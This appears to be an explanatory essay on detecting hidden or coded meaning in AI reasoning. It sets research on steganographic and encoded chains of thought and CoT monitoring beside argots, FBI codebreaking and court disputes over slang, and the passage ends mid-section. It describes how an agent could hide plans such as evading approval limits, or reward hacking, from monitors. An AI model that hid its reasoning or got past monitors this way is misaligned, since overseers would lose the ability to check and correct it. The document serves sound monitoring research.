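# Detecting coded meaning in AI reasoning: what secret vocabularies and steganalysis teach

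## What counts as coded meaning in a model's reasoning?

A large language model continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Since about the end of 2024, the strongest of these models have mostly been reasoning models, which write out their working, called the chain of thought (CoT), before they answer a question. Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and the training rewards attempts that end in a right answer, which makes the writing that led to those answers more likely in future attempts. In the basic form of this training, nobody grades the chain of thought itself.

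Companies now run many models as agents that take actions such as running code, browsing and sending messages. A monitor is a person or program that reads an agent's reasoning or its actions and flags what looks wrong. The monitor is now commonly a second language model, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body. Reading the reasoning is useful because models have often been open in it about what they are doing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) mentions models that wrote phrases such as "Let's hack" when they exploited a flaw in how their training scored them. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by researchers at OpenAI, found that even a weak monitor of a strong agent does better when it can see the agent's reasoning.

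Monitoring a model's reasoning depends on the words meaning what they appear to mean. If an agent that pays a company's invoices wrote, "Split the transfer so that no part reaches the approval limit," a monitor would flag it. But suppose the agent had learned in training to use *loaf* for a transfer and *toaster* for the approval check. It could then write, "Cut the loaf so that no slice is too thick for the toaster." The agent could still follow the plan, but the monitor would see only a sentence about breakfast. A careful monitor might still find that odd in an invoice agent's reasoning, so a code would be harder to detect if its words suited the agent's task.

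### Why the text matters to the model

Codes in the CoT are a concern mainly because models use the CoT to work through hard problems, not just to comment on them. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which produce each token by passing information upwards through a fixed stack of layers. The upper layers' results can reach the lower layers only if the model writes a token, which then enters at the bottom in the next round. A long enough series of steps, each needing the result of the last, therefore has to go through the text. Korbak and colleagues compare the CoT to working memory. It serves much the same purpose as the paper on which someone does long multiplication.

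That argument shows that the text must contain information the model uses, but not that a human can read that information. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model could in principle give its tokens completely different meanings. They think current models don't, because the first stage of training, on huge amounts of human writing, leaves a strong tendency to use words as people use them. Further training can erode that tendency.

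Much safety planning still relies on the default. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) sketches a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Developers first show that the model cannot take a dangerous action, such as copying itself out of the company's servers, without a CoT. They then show that a monitor would catch any CoT that made the action possible. If both hold, a CoT that doesn't mention escape is good evidence that no escape is under way. That inference fails if the CoT can contain the plan in coded language.

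### Older words for hidden meaning

People hid meanings in ordinary language long before models existed, and the terms used here come from them. An argot, or cant, is a group's vocabulary that outsiders cannot readily understand. A code word is an ordinary or invented word with an agreed meaning different from its usual one, like the invoice agent's *loaf*. A cipher is a rule for replacing letters or other symbols, regardless of what the text means. For example, moving every letter one place along the alphabet turns *bank* into *cbol*.

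A cipher hides what a message says, but anyone can see that *cbol* is not English and that someone is hiding something. Steganography is hiding a message so that observers don't notice it exists. The innocent text or picture in which a message could be hidden is called the cover. Steganalysis is deciding from the evidence whether something contains a hidden message.

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) describe the classical statistical standard for good steganography in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*. A text with a hidden message should be indistinguishable from samples of a benign reference distribution, which is the distribution of texts with no hidden message. Relative entropy measures, in bits, how far apart two distributions are.

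### Sending a message and thinking in code

*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) sorts the ways a model can use a code by whether the text looks innocent and whether the model computes anything by writing it.

Steganographic messaging passes on information the model already has. Suppose a purchasing agent has seen one supplier's bid of forty thousand dollars and ends an e-mail to a rival supplier with "Please send a signed copy for our records. Thank you." The first letters of the last five words spell *forty*. The agent already had the number when it began the e-mail and did not work anything out by writing the sentence.

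In openly encoded reasoning, the model works something out in a format that nobody would take for normal prose. Suppose it has to add 7, 4, 4 and 5 and keep only the remainder after division by 3. It writes "dov kel mip kel", where *mip* stands for 0, *dov* for 1 and *kel* for 2, to record the running remainders 1, 2, 0 and 2. At each step, the model reads its last word, adds the next number to that remainder and writes the word for the new one. A monitor can't decode the words, but it can detect that the text is unreadable and raise the alarm for that reason alone.

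In steganographic reasoning, the model does the same sum inside a text about something else. For example, a user asks for a fruit salad recipe, and the model writes, "Slice a pear, then a plum, then an apple, then another plum." The order of the fruit encodes the arithmetic, with apple as 0, pear as 1 and plum as 2. The recipe still works, and a reader has little reason to look at the order because it doesn't affect the salad.

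This last kind is the serious one for the safety case. A monitor with a rule against gibberish can respond to "dov kel mip kel" by stopping the agent, but that rule is useless against the recipe. In discussing the argument from silence, Schulz and colleagues say that on tasks that need a lot of written reasoning, steganographic reasoning is essentially the only thing that must be ruled out before the absence of a thought in the CoT proves anything.

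### A dispute over names

Researchers do not agree on terminology. Anwar and colleagues use "steganographic" and "encoded" reasoning interchangeably for any reasoning that a monitor cannot understand but that is still useful to the model. By that definition, the nonsense words and the fruit salad are the same phenomenon. Schulz and colleagues use "encoded reasoning" only for openly illegible reasoning and distinguish it from steganographic reasoning. A year earlier, Schulz, writing alone, used "encoded reasoning" as the broad term for three forms: linguistic drift, where the model slides into its own dialect; steganography; and alien reasoning, where the concepts themselves are foreign to human readers.

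Some of this lumping is harmless. Anwar and colleagues have a decent reason for it, since they propose to measure how much more a text helps those who know the code than those who don't, and that measure doesn't depend on whether the text looks strange. Other cases mislead. *NEST* (2026), a study of whether prompting alone can get models to reason in secret, criticizes several works for saying "steganographic" when a reader can see that something is being hidden. In 2025, Skaf and colleagues trained models against a monitor that searched the CoT for particular strings, and described the result as steganographic chain of thought. On Schulz and colleagues' reading, the models had learned to avoid the flagged words while their reasoning stayed legible.

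That result is far from proof that models can reason inside innocent-looking prose. In their own experiments, Schulz and colleagues found that models readily learned messaging and open encoding, but steganographic reasoning mostly took several times as much training or an unusually convenient cover, and sometimes never appeared. It is therefore useful to have separate terms, and Schulz's older convention is the most convenient. Encoded reasoning is any written reasoning that the model can use but a reader without the code cannot follow, and steganographic reasoning is the subset that looks like innocent reasoning about something else.

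### Things that look like a code and are not

A CoT can mislead its reader without containing any code. Suppose a model faces a multiple-choice question about rivers, and a stray note in the prompt gives the answer as B. The model picks B because of the note, then writes a paragraph on drainage basins that never mentions it. The words in that paragraph have their ordinary meanings, but the reasoning they describe did not produce the answer. This is unfaithful reasoning, and decoding can't reveal the real cause because the text doesn't contain it in any form. The fruit salad example also misleads about what the model is doing, but a reader with the key could recover the real reasoning from the text.

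Unfaithful text is most likely where the model could have managed without writing. Schulz borrows a distinction from Emmons and colleagues between CoT as computation, which the model needs to reach the result, and CoT as rationalisation, which it does not need and may add afterwards. Emmons and colleagues found that current models report their steps faithfully when the CoT is computation but cannot be relied on to do so when it is rationalisation. This is compatible with the safety case, which requires only that the model be unable to reason its way to something dangerous without the monitor seeing it. Irrelevant padding does not weaken that claim.

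A model can also do some of its reasoning in its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Studying the model's vocabulary cannot reveal this unwritten reasoning, and the share of reasoning done this way seems to be growing. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), a paper from OpenAI, reports that models which predict text better after the first stage of training also reason better without a CoT. According to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026), OpenAI acknowledged when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 that the model writes out its reasoning less often than earlier ones, and said that it had not intended this. Some experimental designs feed activations straight back into the model without turning them into words, which researchers call neuralese or latent reasoning.

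Filler tokens are an intermediate case. Schulz cites work by Pfau and colleagues in which models did better when they could produce a string of meaningless tokens before answering. The extra positions gave the models room for more computation in parallel. The benefit comes from the number of tokens, so there is no message to decipher.

Shorthand can look like coded meaning, and it will cause most false alarms. A model that writes "bal neg, retry w/ smaller amt" is saving space, and anyone who knows the task can expand the note without a key. Developers have a motive to encourage shorthand because long CoTs cost money. Schulz points out that if training compresses the text enough, readers could eventually lose the ability to reconstruct its meaning, and the shorthand would become an argot even though nobody wanted secrecy. No sharp line separates the two. The strange vocabulary in the CoT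 of OpenAI's o3 model falls somewhere between them, and Anwar and colleagues say it is unclear whether the words are benign or an attempt at encoding.

The definition should not require intent, because a model can drift into a code that nobody chose, and a monitor would be just as unable to read it. Alien reasoning, as Schulz describes it, is the hardest case to classify. He compares reading it to a layperson reading a proof in very abstract mathematics, where the words may be familiar but following them takes knowledge the reader doesn't have. If a capable enough reader could learn the concepts, this reasoning is closer to a difficult textbook than to a cipher, but that distinction is of little help to a monitor that has to decide within seconds.

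### Noticing, decoding and showing use

A detector of coded reasoning flags some texts and passes others. A flagged text counts as a hit if it contains a code and a false alarm if it doesn't. A passed text counts as a miss if it contains a code and a correct pass if it doesn't. Making the detector flag texts more readily generally increases both hits and false alarms.

Measuring those rates requires examples whose correct label is known. UK AISI built a monitor to find cheating by models in its evaluations, revised it several times to reduce false alarms, and then ran it on cases of cheating that people had identified by hand to estimate how many it missed. The institute still treats its counts as lower bounds. People can recognise cheating when they read it, but without the key they can't tell steganographic reasoning that a monitor missed from innocent reasoning that it correctly passed,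 so researchers have no naturally occurring set of known cases to test on. They can create artificial cases by teaching a model a code, but the miss rate they measure applies only to that code. They also lack examples known to be innocent. Anwar and colleagues call it circular to define a reference distribution of benign reasoning when nobody can yet tell which traces are benign.

"Detecting a code" can also mean three different jobs: noticing that a code exists, decoding it, and showing that the model uses it to think. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. In the fruit salad example, someone who collects a few thousand of the model's recipes and finds that the order of the fruit follows the numbers elsewhere in the prompt has noticed a code. Working out that plum means 2 is decoding it. Neither shows that the model uses the code to think, because the sum is so easy that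 a current model could do it without writing anything and then arrange the fruit to match. In that case, the model would be using the code for messaging, with itself as the recipient.

Testing whether a model uses its hidden working requires changing that working. Schulz and colleagues corrupted one value and observed what the model wrote next. For example, if a tester changes the first *plum* to *pear*, the text now encodes a 1 where the model had written a 2. A model that relies on the recipe will carry the error forward and write *plum* and then *pear*, while one that keeps the sum in its activations will still write *apple* and then *plum*. In their successful runs, no model returned to the correct values when the corruption came after the first three or four steps. Most carried the error forward, and the rest lost track of the calculation. Schulz and colleagues call this good but not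 conclusive evidence, because the altered text puts the model in a situation it never encountered in training, and the test shows only which source the model follows when the text and the activations disagree.

A tester can also show that suspicious words matter without knowing what they mean, by replacing them and seeing the model's answers get worse. Measuring Anwar and colleagues' steganographic gap doesn't require a translation either. The gap is how much more a text helps a reader who may know the code than a comparable trusted reader who does not. Noticing coded text may be enough for a monitor that only has to stop an agent. An investigator who wants to say what the agent was planning has to decode the text, and also needs evidence of use to claim that the hidden text was part of how the agent reached its decision.

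## How do linguists and investigators work out a secret vocabulary?

Speakers of an argot usually take an ordinary language and change some of its words, mostly in a few regular ways, so an analyst who speaks that language and knows the usual methods can undo much of the disguise. The linguist Michael Halliday's *Anti-Languages* (1976), the classic account, compares the speech of Elizabethan vagabonds, the Calcutta underworld and Polish prisoners. It calls each an anti-language because it belonged to a group that set itself up as an alternative to the society around it.

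### How speakers build an argot

The simplest way to make a secret vocabulary is to replace old words with new ones, which Halliday calls relexicalisation. Speakers replace only some words, mainly those for the group's own business, such as types of crime, tools, the police and punishments. Elizabethan writers recorded more than twenty names for classes of vagabond, including *prigger of prancers* for a horse thief. They also recorded names for the roles in a single theft: the *lift* stole the package, the *marker* took it from him, and the *santer* waited outside to carry it off.

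A group often has far more words than it needs for the subjects that matter most to it, which Halliday calls overlexicalisation. He cites Bhaktiprasad Mallik's study of the Calcutta underworld, which lists 21 words for "bomb" and 41 for "police". A few of these name subtypes, but most are plain synonyms. London slang today is also overlexicalised. Thorne, in *Police and politicians need a better understanding of slang*, lists *skengs*, *ramsays*, *shanks* and *swords* for knives, and *spinners*, *mashes* and *burners* for handguns. An analyst who keeps finding different odd nouns in the same kind of sentence can guess, before translating any of them, that their subject is important to the group. But each word then appears less often, so the analyst has fewer examples of it to work from.

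Many code words are old words with new meanings. Rotwelsch, the cant of beggars, thieves and travelling craftsmen in German-speaking Europe, used *Bau* (lodge) to mean a prison and "to buy the ape" to mean getting drunk. It also borrowed many words, including *jom* (day) and *leile* (night) from Hebrew and *Bock* (hunger) from Romani. Polari, an argot of British actors, fairground showmen and gay men, took *bona* (good) from Italian. Other code words are compounds. In Elizabethan cant, *cheat* meant roughly "thing which", so a *smelling-cheat* was a nose, *crashing-cheats* were teeth and a *belly-cheat* was an apron. Anyone who worked out *cheat* from one of these could make a fair guess at the others.

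Verlan, a French slang, rearranges the syllables of words. Its name is *l'envers* ("the reverse") with its syllables swapped, and *flic*, a word for a policeman, becomes *keuf*. A listener who knows the rule can often recover the original word, although speakers make this harder by dropping final vowels. Once too many outsiders know a word, speakers may reverse it again. For example, *Arabe* became *beur*, which later became *rebeu*.

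Speakers of a secret vocabulary change the words but mostly keep the grammar of the host language, which helps the analyst a great deal. Verlan users, for example, typically put one or two altered words into an otherwise French sentence. If a thief writes, "He snibbed two grollets off the porter," an English speaker can tell that snibbing is something a person does, that grollets can be counted, and that the porter had at least two. Every further sentence narrows the possible meanings.

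The same cues can mislead. A man from a Black Forest village that had its own dialect related to Rotwelsch wrote home from a wartime prison and sent greetings to "Schofel and Bock". The censors let the letter through, apparently because they took these for people's names. *Schofel* meant "bad" and *Bock* meant "hunger", and the family would have understood that the prisoners were starving. The code words fitted the grammar of the sentence so well that only someone who knew the family or the dialect had reason to suspect them.

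Some argot words also have no one-word equivalent. Mallik recorded a Calcutta word for swallowing a stolen object to avoid detection, and another for a kidnapper of sleeping children. Both are easy to explain in English or standard Bengali, but an analyst who looks only for one-word translations will miss them.

### What argots are for besides secrecy

Mallik asked 400 criminals and others on the margins of the law why they used the argot. Of the 385 who replied, 158 said they needed secrecy and 132 mentioned expressive force or verbal art. Secrecy was the most common answer, but about three in five people gave another answer or didn't know. The survey is limited because people may not know why their group talks as it does. Halliday acknowledges this but still thinks secrecy is unlikely to be the main cause.

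Halliday's better evidence comes from Polish prisons, where inmates divided themselves into "people" and "suckers". A prisoner could fall to the rank of sucker by selling the secret language to the police, which fits the explanation that the language was for keeping secrets. But he could also fall by breaking the rules of verbal contests or by maliciously refusing to learn the language. Such a refusal shows that a man doesn't accept the inmates' hierarchy, but it gives the guards no information. Halliday concludes that the language helped to create and maintain that hierarchy.

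Speed is another motive, and written records show it best. Jacqueline Taschner and Arthur Eberhart, two codebreaking specialists at the FBI (1985), explain that a drug dealer would be unlikely to write out that John Doe had paid him $58,500 for a kilogram of cocaine on New Year's Day. He would more likely write "1 k JD 58.5 1/1". The entry does disguise the sale, as they say, but a shopkeeper with nothing to hide might shorten his accounts in much the same way to save time. Doctors also use many slang abbreviations that patients can't follow, but they seem to have designed very few of them to keep patients from understanding.

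An unfamiliar vocabulary is therefore weak evidence of an intention to hide anything.

### Fixing the meaning of a word

In *Duppying Yoots in a Dog Eat Dog World, kmt*, Tim Grant (2017) describes how he works out the meaning of slang for English courts. He often starts out knowing nothing about the variety of slang, and he relies on a method he can explain to a jury. An invented case shows how such a method works.

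Police have three months of messages between two men, Ray and Colin. One Tuesday, Ray asks whether Colin has any umbrellas for Friday. Colin says he has six, but two are wet, and he wants £140 for a dry one and £80 for a wet one. Ray says he will take the dry ones.

The analyst begins by collecting every use of *umbrella*, *wet* and *dry* from the first two months and leaves the third unread. The collection has to include uses that look innocent, because a meaning that fits only the suspicious ones may be the analyst's own invention.

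The next step is to look for places where the ordinary meaning of "umbrella" doesn't fit. Few people pay £140 for an umbrella, and a wet one dries in an afternoon, so rain should not take £60 off the price. Elsewhere Colin mentions walking home with four umbrellas in his coat pockets and complains that another won't charge. Several unrelated misfits like these are much stronger evidence than one strange sentence.

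The analyst then tests each candidate meaning against all the messages. Concert tickets and bags of drugs fail because they don't need charging, and laptops fail because four of them won't fit in a coat. Phones work if "wet" means still locked to the previous owner's account and "drying" means unlocking.

A candidate meaning that fits the conversation still needs evidence from outside it. Four dry umbrellas at £140 come to £560, and bank records show that Ray withdrew that sum on the Friday morning. This confirms the number and the price but not the goods, since four of anything at £140 would cost the same. A repair shop's ledger is better evidence because it records that the shop bought four used phones from Ray on the Saturday.

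Finally, the analyst writes down predictions for the third month's messages, then reads them. *Umbrella* occurs nine times. In eight messages it makes sense as "phone", and wet ones are again cheaper. In the ninth, Colin tells Ray to take an umbrella because it's pouring, and it did rain that day. The word still has its ordinary meaning as well as the coded one, so the analyst can't replace it with "phone" everywhere. No one has yet shown that the phones were stolen, either. An honest trader may buy locked phones too, and it would take something like a list of serial numbers to settle the question.

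Investigators in real cases seldom have so much to work with. In 2008 an attacker hit a pregnant girl with an iron bar and pushed her into a London canal. She survived, and police found an online chat in which her former boyfriend, Brandon Jolie, and his friend Kingsley Ogundele discussed getting a drug addict to "duppy" her. Both men made grime, a London style of music, so Grant collected about 100,000 words from a grime fan forum. *Duppy* appeared four times. Three were in one conversation about a Bob Marley song, in which a duppy is a ghost. In the fourth, a performer shouted that he would duppy the crowd and mimed machine-gunning it. Grant concluded that the verb meant "kill", or turn someone into a ghost.

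A single example of the verb is weak evidence for this reading, and Grant warns that this is generally true of a handful of lines. It is persuasive mainly because the surrounding messages were already about attacking the girl. The Independent reported that the court sentenced Ogundele to 18 years and Jolie to 14 for conspiracy to murder.

People's reactions to a word can be better evidence of its meaning than a large collection of examples. Grant worked on two cases that depended on the meaning of "allow it". In one, a gang member had shouted the phrase during a fatal attack, and the court needed to know whether he was urging the others on. In the forum material it meant something like "leave it alone", the reverse of what most jurors would assume. Witness interviews confirmed this by describing how the attackers let go and stopped when they heard it, and both sides accepted Grant's reading.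 In the other case, a woman had reportedly said "allow it" while trying to move away from a man she accused of rape. Nobody had comparable evidence of how her circle used the phrase, the jury accepted that it might have meant consent, and the man went free.

If the suspect text is a model's reasoning, a log of the agent's actions could serve the same purpose as Ray's bank records or the witnesses' accounts, but only when the reasoning leads to an action that the log captures.

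Codes for numbers are usually easier to confirm than codes for words. Taschner and Eberhart describe bookmakers who hid telephone numbers behind a ten-letter keyword such as *CUMBERLAND*, with C for 1, U for 2 and so on, ending with D for 0. A codebreaker collects the ten letters, rearranges them until they spell something, and looks up the resulting numbers in a directory. A wrong keyword would mostly produce numbers belonging to nobody of interest. In another case, a chemist wrote his drug laboratory's notebooks in numbers. The codebreakers found that A to G were 1, 3, 11, 19, 37, 55 and 87, the atomic numbers in the first column of the periodic table. A periodic table hung on the wall by his workbench.

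They also describe a false alarm in which police investigating a theft of antiques found a block of jumbled letters on the front door of the house next to the burgled one. The letters were a real cipher, but the decoded message was about a paperboy collecting money for the *Post*.

### The doll letters

Velvalee Dickinson, who sold dolls to wealthy collectors from her shop in New York, sent five letters to an address in Buenos Aires in 1942. The letters looked like doll collectors' gossip but reported on American warships. According to the FBI's *Velvalee Dickinson Doll Woman*, wartime censors stopped one of them because they found its contents odd. The writer, supposedly a woman in Portland, Oregon, said she had left three Old English dolls at a "wonderful doll hospital" and mentioned fish nets and balloons. FBI codebreakers thought the dolls were probably three warships, the hospital a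 shipyard, and the nets the barriers that kept submarines out of West Coast ports.

At that point the reading was a plausible guess. Dolls do go to doll hospitals, and a reader determined to find ships could find them in many letters about repairs. The case became strong because the post office returned the other four letters, marked "Address Unknown", to the women named as senders on the envelopes. The women said the signatures looked like theirs and the details about their lives were right, but that they had never written the letters. One letter, supposedly from Springfield, Ohio, had a New York postmark.

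The investigators could now compare the letters with events. One sentence in the Springfield letter contained the misspelling "Distroyed" and mentioned a Mr Shaw who had been ill and would soon be back at work. The destroyer *Shaw* had lost its bow at Pearl Harbor and was about to rejoin the fleet after repairs. Another letter described a Siamese temple dancer, "tore in the middle" but now mended. The codebreakers took this to mean an aircraft carrier hit by a torpedo, and the letter was dated a few days after the carrier *Saratoga* left Puget Sound. A third described a doll in a hula skirt that was in Seattle for repairs, and the navy confirmed that a ship damaged at Pearl Harbor had been in the yard there at the time. Many damaged ships were in West Coast yards that year, so one match could be luck, but several matches in five letters are hard to explain that way.

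None of this identified the writer. Some of the women suspected Dickinson, who had corresponded with all four of them. The FBI matched one letter to her typewriter and the other four to typewriters at hotels where she and her husband had stayed. It also traced about $13,000 in her safe deposit box to Japanese sources. In July 1944 she pleaded guilty to breaking the censorship laws in exchange for prosecutors dropping the espionage charges, and she received the maximum sentence of ten years.

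She then admitted writing the letters and said that the dolls' names stood for types of ship and that the code had come from the Japanese naval attaché. Analysts rarely get to check their work against the code's user. Her admission confirmed their central reading, but the FBI's account doesn't report that she confirmed the readings of the nets and balloons. The FBI notes in a later summary of the case that the reason the letters had the wrong address remains unknown. If the address had been right, four of the five letters might never have reached an investigator.

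### When the expert supplies the meaning

American courts generally let police officers explain drug slang to juries. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, has reasoned that dealers use jargon to keep outsiders from understanding them, so its meaning is a specialised subject that juries need help with. The Ninth Circuit (2018), the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld such testimony and did not find it unfairly prejudicial.

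The usual objection is that an officer who already believes the defendants are dealers will take any vague remark to be about drugs. In the Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Freeman* (2007), none of the intercepted calls referred explicitly to cocaine, but a detective testified that they were about cocaine. He may have been right, since dealers have good reason to avoid the word, but people talking about something else wouldn't have used it either.

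In *United States v. Hermanek* (2002), another Ninth Circuit case, an FBI agent named Broderick testified for about 14 days and interpreted many of more than 200 intercepted calls. The defendants accepted that he could translate established slang, such as *boy* for heroin, and accepted his account of a kind of pig Latin that turned *one* into *wizone*. They objected to his readings of expressions he had first met in their case. He had told the jury that "cookies" and "Gucci watches" meant cocaine, that "put the kids to bed" meant storing it and that "it's all good" meant it was available. He said *thing* could mean cocaine or a drug deal, and *things* could mean guns. He testified that he was familiar with "Gucci watches" as a drug term, then conceded under cross-examination that he had never heard it used that way before.

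Broderick said he had worked out these meanings from context, including his knowledge of the defendants, the evidence police had seized and conversations with an informant. The informant, who had taken part in one of the calls, first said that "52" meant $5,200 for a pound of marijuana. He later said it meant $15,200 for a kilogram of cocaine, as the prosecution believed. The appeals court thought that if a participant had trouble decoding his own conversation, there was less reason to trust an outsider's interpretation.

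The court held that years of experience did not establish the reliability of these readings. Broderick needed to explain how specific knowledge led him to the meaning he gave each phrase. The judges did accept his readings of numbers as prices, because he had seen the same price codes in other local cases and could check them against the going price of cocaine. But he took "39" as $13,900 in one conversation and $3,900 in another. The more freely an expert can vary a reading like this, the easier it is to match the market price, and the less a match proves. The defendants won the argument about words, but Punch and Jurists' *U.S. v. Hermanek* records that the court found the errors harmless, meaning that they probably had not affected the verdict.

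The case led to a safeguard, which *United States v. Wright* restates. A qualified officer may explain common drug jargon, but for words first encountered in the case at hand, the government must show that the officer's method is reliable. The Ninth Circuit (2004) accepted testimony from an agent who had explained his method, questioned a member of the organisation and gone through its ledgers. In a later case about people with ties to the Mexican Mafia, the Ninth Circuit (2022) said that trial judges must explicitly find that the government's expert testimony is reliable. It did not require a separate hearing, though it thought one would have been prudent.

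A blind test would show how often the officer's method goes wrong, which his explanation of it doesn't. Someone could mix the suspects' calls with calls between people who have nothing to do with drugs, remove the names, and count how often he interprets the calls in each group as being about cocaine. If the rates were about the same, his interpretations would be worthless as evidence, however well he explained them.

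In a recent English murder trial, an expert's interpretation of a slang word shifted with his view of the speakers. MacLeod (2021), in *Art vs Craft*, reports that police had asked a former gang member, whom she calls Mr X, to interpret two prison phone calls containing the word *killy*. He said it meant the feeling of wanting to kill. MacLeod, working for the defence, gathered tweets containing the word over nine days and discarded those about people and places called Killy. In the great majority of the remaining 579, it meant a close friend. A few used it for a wish to kill, but as an adjective. One caller had said "my killy" while reassuring the other that he loved him. *Killy* is a noun in that phrase, so Mr X's definition made no sense there.

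The tweets showed that *killy* had a second possible meaning that fitted the sentence better, though they couldn't establish what one prisoner meant on one day. Mr X then agreed that the word could mean a close friend, but maintained that it meant "killer friend" if the men belonged to a street gang. He had not offered that definition before. His translation therefore depended on what sort of people the speakers were, which was close to what the prosecution was trying to prove.

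MacLeod recommends that experts avoid learning the wider facts of a case while they analyse the language. This is hard to reconcile with Grant's use of interviews and other case material, without which he could not have settled the meaning of "allow it". Analysts can combine the two approaches by writing down a reading and its alternatives from the language alone, and only then opening the case file. Anyone can then check whether the reading was confirmed by the facts or derived from them.

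## How well can software find code words?

An analyst can work through three months of messages between two men, but the forums where people sell drugs and stolen data hold hundreds of thousands of threads. Programs that search these forums for code words mostly automate one step of the analyst's procedure, which is noticing that a word appears where its ordinary meaning doesn't fit.

Programs that find code words rely on an old idea in linguistics, that words with similar meanings tend to have similar neighbours. "Cup" and "mug" both occur near "tea", "handle" and "wash". If a word has one set of neighbours in most writing and a very different set on one forum, it probably means something else on that forum.

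A program has to turn neighbouring words into numbers to compare them. Suppose it counts how often four words appear near "mango" on a cookery forum and on a drug sales forum, and does the same for some other words. The counts here are invented.

| Word and forum | ripe | juice | gram | dealer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mango, cookery | 8 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| mango, drug sales | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| lemon, cookery | 7 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
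| lemon, drug sales | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| hash, drug sales | 0 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| cocaine, drug sales | 1 | 0 | 6 | 7 |

Each row is a vector, which one can picture as an arrow. The usual way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity, which for counts like these runs from 0 (no neighbours in common) to 1 (the same neighbours in the same proportions). The program multiplies the matching entries, adds up the results and divides the total by the product of the two arrows' lengths. For the two "mango" rows, the sum is 8×1 + 6×1 + 1×6 + 0×8 = 20. The lengths are √101 and √102, so the similarity is about 20/101.5, or 0.20, which makes "mango" suspicious. "Lemon" isn't suspicious because its similarity is 0.99, even though people mention lemons less often on the drug forum.

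On the drug forum, "mango" has a similarity of 0.99 to both "hash" and "cocaine". From the counts, the program can detect that "mango" is probably code for a drug, but it can't identify which one.

### Comparing a word across two bodies of text

Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Reading Thieves' Cant*, built a system called Cantreader around this comparison. It trains a small neural network to predict a word's neighbours, rather than using raw counts, and uses the network's internal weights for that word as its vector. Training starts from random values, so vectors from separate networks are not comparable. When the researchers trained a standard network twice on the same text, the two vectors for each word had an average similarity of only 0.49. They solved this by training one network on both corpora (bodies of text) together, with a separate vector for each word in each corpus. When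 they used the same text as both corpora, the average similarity rose to 0.98.

Cantreader compared how words were used in about 376,000 threads from four criminal forums, including the drug market Silk Road, and in 1.2 million Reddit threads. "Popcorn", which could mean marijuana on Silk Road, had a similarity of 0.256 between Silk Road and Reddit. A word can also score low because it is used unusually on Reddit, where "damage", for example, mostly comes up in talk about video games. Cantreader therefore also compared Reddit with Wikipedia and dropped such words. "Popcorn" scored 0.474 in that comparison, so it stayed on the list of suspected code words.

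Cantreader flagged 3,462 words. Yuan and colleagues tested it on 774 known code words, and it found 598 of them, a recall (the share of real code words found) of 77%. They also checked 200 of the other flagged words by hand and judged 182 to be real, a precision (the share of flagged words that are real code words) of 91%.

The 91% figure is open to doubt. Cantreader flags a word if its similarity is well below the average for words with about as many dictionary senses. The researchers set the cut-off so that about 5% of ordinary words would fall below it by chance if the scores followed a bell curve. One run had a vocabulary of 75,419 words, so chance alone would have flagged nearly 3,800, more than the whole final list. Either the scores didn't follow a bell curve or the people checking the words were too generous. Such a cut-off will also flag some words on a forum whose members use no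 code.

The method needs an ordinary corpus for comparison, which is hard to find for a model's reasoning. It also needs many uses of each word. Cantreader ignores any word with fewer than 20 different contexts in either corpus, and copies of the same post don't count as different contexts. It can't directly assess an invented word such as "chocolope", a kind of marijuana, because the word doesn't appear in the Reddit corpus. The researchers added a step for these words that flags any with at least five known code words among its 40 closest neighbours in vector space. This step flagged 522 words, and the researchers confirmed 478 of them.

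### Judging a single sentence

An intercepted message may use a code word only once. *Detecting Word Substitutions in Text* (Fong, Roussinov and Skillicorn, 2008) describes an older method that can work with one sentence because it takes its statistics from the web. In its scenario, someone knows that a program is scanning messages for "attack" and replaces it with a word that is about equally common, so "We expect that the attack will happen tonight" becomes "We expect that the campaign will happen tonight."

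One of their measures used the search engine Yahoo to count the pages containing all the words of a sentence, with and without the suspect word. Leaving out "attack" raised the count from 2.42 million to 5.78 million, a factor of 2.4. Leaving out "campaign" raised it from 1.63 million to 5.78 million, a factor of 3.5. "Campaign" fits less well, but both factors are below the best cut-off, 4.6, so this measure alone would flag neither sentence. Another measure counted the pages containing the suspect word together with the phrase that follows it. Yahoo found "attack will happen" on 9,260 pages and "campaign will happen" on only 132. The cut-off was 612, so this measure would flag only "campaign".

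The measures were each weak, but they made mistakes on different sentences, so the researchers combined them. They took 1,714 sentences from the e-mails of the energy company Enron and made a copy of each with the first noun swapped. The combined detector caught 95% of the altered sentences and wrongly flagged 11% of the originals. On more formal American writing from 1961, it caught 84% and wrongly flagged 16%.

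This was an easy test, because the researchers chose the replacement nouns by frequency and ignored their meaning. One altered sentence reads, "please let me know if you have this men". People who agree on a code usually choose words that fit the context better. Fong and colleagues mention that al Qaeda for a time used "wedding" to mean "attack". Both happen at a set place and time, and people have to arrive on time for both, so most sentences about one also make sense about the other.

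False alarms are also a problem. If one sentence in a million contains a substitution, a 10% false alarm rate means the detector flags about 100,000 ordinary sentences along with the coded one. The researchers suggest using the detector only as a filter before closer analysis.

### Filling in the blank

A moderator often knows what topic people are hiding without knowing their words for it. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation*, start from a list of plain terms such as "heroin" and "marijuana". Their program finds sentences containing those terms, blanks out the terms, and uses BERT, a language model trained to guess missing words, to predict what could fill the gaps. If people on a forum write "pot" where others write "marijuana", "pot" should be among the likely guesses.

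Many sentences are too ambiguous to help. "Why is it so hard to find ___?" could be about drugs, jobs or gold. The program therefore keeps a sentence only if one of the plain terms is among BERT's top five predictions for the blank. It then adds up the probability that BERT assigns to each word across the remaining sentences and ranks the words by their totals.

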